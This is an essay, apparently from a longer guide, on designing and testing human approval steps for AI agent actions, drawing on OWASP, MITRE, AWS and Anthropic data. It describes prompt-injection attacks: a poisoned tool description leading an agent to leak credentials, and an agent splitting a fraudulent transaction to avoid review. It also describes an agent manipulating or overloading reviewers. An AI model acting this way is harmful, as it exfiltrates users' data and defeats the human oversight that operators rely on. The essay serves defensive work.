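Judging actions one at a time misses harm that comes from their combination. OWASP describes a customer service agent that an attacker manipulates into extracting valuable customer records and sending them out through an automated email system. Looking up customers and sending email are both part of the agent's job.

MITRE records a similar demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which the attacker put instructions in a tool's description, the text an agent reads to learn how to use the tool. Following these instructions, the agent read files containing credentials, put the contents into one of the tool's input fields, and called the tool, sending the credentials to the attacker's server. Reading a local file is routine, and the user may well have wanted the tool call, so neither looks alarming by itself.

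One remedy is to let earlier actions change the rating of later ones. Once an agent has read credentials or confidential records, any call that sends data outside could need approval, even if the tool normally doesn't. In the office example this would add few requests, because the 8 emails already need approval and only actions like outside invitations and web requests would be new. It would add many more for an agent that handles confidential records all day and constantly calls outside services. A developer could approve a short list of destinations for such an agent in advance and require approval only for others.

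Splitting an action between agents can also hide its size. In another OWASP scenario, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent transaction through several agents with lower privileges. Approval is split among them, so the transaction avoids manual verification. A threshold on the running total, as in the earlier refund example, would catch this if every part of the transaction carried the same identifier.

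## Building the approval step and checking that it works

Once a developer has decided which actions need approval, ordinary program code has to hold those actions, show them to someone and carry out the decision. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a supplier £4,800. A sound approval step would work like this:

1. The program reads the model's proposed call, finds that payments need approval, and stores the call without running it.
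2. It shows the approver the payment function, the payee's account number and the amount. It copies these values from the stored call and does not rely on the agent's description of them.
3. A person with authority over payments accepts or refuses, through a login that the agent cannot use. If nobody answers in time, the payment doesn't happen.
4. The program checks that the call it is about to run matches the one the person accepted, and runs it once. If the amount or the account has changed, it asks again.
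5. It records the request, the decision, the person who made it and the result.

OWASP and MITRE both ask for the agent to pause while a person decides, and OWASP also recommends logging. Neither OWASP's 2025 Excessive Agency entry nor MITRE's AML.M0029 specifies what the approver has to see or requires the program to run the call that the approver saw. OWASP's principle of complete mediation comes close to requiring the latter, but it only requires checking each call against policy, and a payment altered after approval can still pass that check. Showing the exact call and running only that call are therefore engineering practice. A team could skip either and still claim to follow the guidance, but its approvals wouldn't reliably show that a person had accepted the call that ran.

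The remaining details also come from engineering sources. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* tells developers to set a time limit, pass unanswered requests to a second reviewer, and normally block the action if nobody responds. It also tells them to log the reviewer's identity, when the request was sent and answered, the operation, the decision and any escalation.

Sometimes the exact call doesn't tell the approver enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper on agents and filesystems, found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever code the script contains. The approver needs to see the script's contents or, better, a list of the files it would change.

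### In the extension or in the downstream system

AWS's documented patterns mostly put the approval check in the application or workflow that runs the agent, which is between OWASP's two places for it. Besides the user-confirmation feature described earlier, Bedrock Agents has a feature called return of control. It hands the whole call to the application, which can validate it, change its parameters, ask a person or reject it. Developers switch this on for a group of actions, so if a group contains a read function and a delete function, the application has to handle both.

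AWS recommends these two features when the person using the application is also the approver. For a separate reviewer, it suggests Step Functions, its service for running workflows. The workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application. The reviewer decides there, and the application returns the token with a success or failure message. Only the application holds the credentials for resuming the workflow.

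All three patterns protect only the calls that pass through that application or workflow. A reporting script or another agent that can call the payment function directly bypasses the check. A check in the payment service itself covers every caller, including a compromised extension. But the service receives an amount and an account, not the user's original request or the document the agent had just read, so its confirmation screen may give the approver little basis for a decision.

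For serious actions, it seems best to split the work. The approval application, which has the context, asks the person for approval and then signs a record of the exact call. The payment service refuses any transfer without a matching record. This works only if the agent can't access the signing key, and if the developer controls the payment service or its owner offers such a feature. A developer who uses someone else's mail service may have to settle for a check in the extension.

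Developers also have to decide whether one approval can cover later actions. AWS accepts this for routine operations if each standing approval applies to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource and can be revoked. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type, because that removes human oversight of them.

### Overloaded and misled reviewers

An approval step can work as designed and still fail because the person approves something harmful. OWASP's agentic threat model covers this under two threats. In one of them, T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop), attackers exploit the limits of human attention with too many requests, too much complexity or false urgency, so reviewers rush and look less closely. The same thing can happen without an attacker, and is usually called approval fatigue.

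In T15, Human Manipulation, an attacker who controls an agent exploits people's trust in it. People grow less sceptical of an agent they talk to every day. ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, is the related entry in OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sending reviewers fewer requests helps with T10 but does little about T15, since a reviewer who gets one request a day may still believe a false explanation of it. A misled person may also take the harmful action themselves, in which case the agent proposes nothing for the approval step to stop. This is presumably why OWASP's defences against T15 include filtering the agent's responses and limiting its ability to show links.

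### How people respond to approval requests

Most of the usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share was 97% by August 2026. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

Many users switch approval off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study of agent autonomy. It reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain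 experience.

Developers describe much the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so actual reviews may be less careful than these figures suggest.

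An approval rate cannot show whether reviewers are doing a good job. Suppose they approve 970 of 1,000 requests. If 30 were harmful and they refused those 30, their review was perfect. If none was harmful, they refused 30 useful actions. If 100 were harmful, they approved at least 70 of them. Anthropic notes that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure how well reviewers do, an experimenter needs requests already known to be harmful.

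Anthropic paid for such a test. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates come from different people and aren't direct evidence that anyone tired. The testers also weren't working on their own code, which may have made them careless. In addition, Anthropic was about to replace manual approval with an automated reviewer it had built.

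Reviewers did much better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while others depended on earlier steps, for example when a harmless-looking attachment contained data that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

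| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

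Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last interface cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also refused slightly more legitimate requests as they were shown more information, so part of the gain may come from their being more cautious in general.

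Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another 35 first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then accepted 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. Yan compared whole designs, so it isn't clear why the people who wrote rules accepted a larger share. Asking users to write their own rules isn't a reliable fix for approval fatigue.

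The refusal rates in these studies range from 13.6% to about 76%, probably mainly because the settings differed. Hossain's volunteers only had to review actions, and half of those actions were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work and saw one bad request among many good ones, which is closer to how people use agents. A company's busy staff will therefore probably do worse than the volunteers, even with a good interface.

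### Playbook 5 and its two weak points

OWASP addresses T10 and T15 in Playbook 5 of its threat model. It tells developers to order the review queue by risk, approve low-risk requests automatically, and cap how often the agent can send notifications and approval requests. Reviewers should get clear, concise summaries written with the help of AI, and the system should spread the work among them so that no one becomes exhausted. OWASP also recommends tamper-proof logs, records of when people override the AI's recommendations, and an alert when someone approves a high-risk request under suspicious conditions after an earlier refusal.

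Most of this is sensible, but the cap on requests needs care. Actions over an agent's limit have to wait or fail. If the program let them run without approval to spare the reviewer, an agent could bypass the check by sending enough requests.

The AI-written summaries are a bigger problem. If the agent explains its own request, an attacker who controls the agent also controls the explanation, which is the danger T15 describes. AWS wants reviewers to have access to the agent's reasoning, along with the proposed action, data sources and possible consequences. Anthropic, by contrast, removes the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving. Including them made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. This reviewer is a model, and people may react differently,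 but there is little reason to think they are harder to persuade.

Hossain and colleagues offer a better way to write the summary, in which separate software records what the agent did and the interface builds its statement from that record, with links to the events behind it. They still call such a summary "a new point of trust". In a separate test, their software flagged 107 of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about some of the others. Nobody in their study saw a deliberately wrong summary, and they say this is the test to run next. Until someone runs that test, the exact call should come first on the screen, with the summary below it as an aid.

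Ordering and filtering requests by risk has a similar weakness. If a score decides which requests people see, a harmful action with a low score runs without human review. The score is then a security control and needs the same protection as the approval step. OWASP suggests "AI trust scoring" for the queue, while AWS warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request can't be the authority on the request's risk. AWS wants fixed rules to decide, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules recheck. A simple way to do this is to let the model raise a request's risk level but never lower it.

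Anthropic's automated reviewer shows how hard it is to set such a filter. Its first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

Even so, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands that human testers mostly accepted, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default in Claude Code. On this evidence, the reviewer is safer than a person clicking through prompts. It can't replace the human decision that AML.M0029 requires, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

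### How many harmful actions still run

If each review takes about 30 seconds, reviewing all 200 of the office assistant's daily actions would take 100 minutes, which few people would keep up. Filtering the requests down to 10 would cut that to 5 minutes, which most people could manage.

Now suppose that an agent attempts 10 harmful actions over a year. The filter sends 80% of them to a reviewer, who refuses 70% of those. On average, 2 run because the filter missed them. Of the 8 that reach the reviewer, 5.6 stop there and 2.4 go ahead. In total, 4.4 of the 10 harmful actions still run:

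10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 4.4

The 70% is an optimistic assumption, close to what Hossain's volunteers achieved with the fuller interfaces. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, 8.9 of the 10 would run.

Sending every action to the reviewer would catch the 2 harmful actions that the filter misses, but it only helps if the reviewer still refuses at least 56% of the harmful ones (0.8 × 0.7). If the extra 190 requests a day push the refusal rate down to 5%, an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmful actions will run. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues more generally that safety is highest when the system sends reviewers only some actions, because reviewers tire. The best share to send depends on the reviewers and their workload, so a company has to measure it.

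Narrower permissions would lower the total without adding to the reviewer's work. If they made half of the 10 actions impossible, only 2.2 would run.

### Checks for an assessor

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight of a running agent needs a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that depends on risk, an independent basis for the reviewer's judgment, and the power to stop the action. An assessor can test for all of these in a copy of the system that holds no real data or money:

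1. Refuse a request, and let another one time out. Look in the downstream system, not just the agent's log, to confirm that neither action ran.
2. Approve a request, then change one parameter before the call runs. The program should ask again. Try to use the same approval twice.
3. Call the protected function by every other available route, such as a second agent, a script or a direct connection. Each route should meet a check or fail.
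4. Compare what the approver saw with what the downstream system received, including the full recipient, amount and file contents.
5. Try to approve a request from an account without the necessary authority, and from the agent's own account.
6. Read the list of standing approvals. Ask who granted each one, what it covers and when it expires. Any rule that allows all shell commands, or any script in a general-purpose language, is in effect an exemption from review.
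7. Take a sample of the actions that the system approved automatically, and have someone with the right expertise judge which of them a person should have seen. This gives an estimate of the filter's misses.
8. With management's agreement, add harmless test requests that reviewers ought to refuse, at the start and end of a shift and among a normal volume of legitimate requests. Record how many they refuse of each kind, since a reviewer who refuses everything would also pass a test made up only of bad requests.
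9. Pick several completed actions and trace each one back through the log to a named person, a time and the exact call. Look for decisions made faster than anyone could read the request, and for refusals that someone later reversed.
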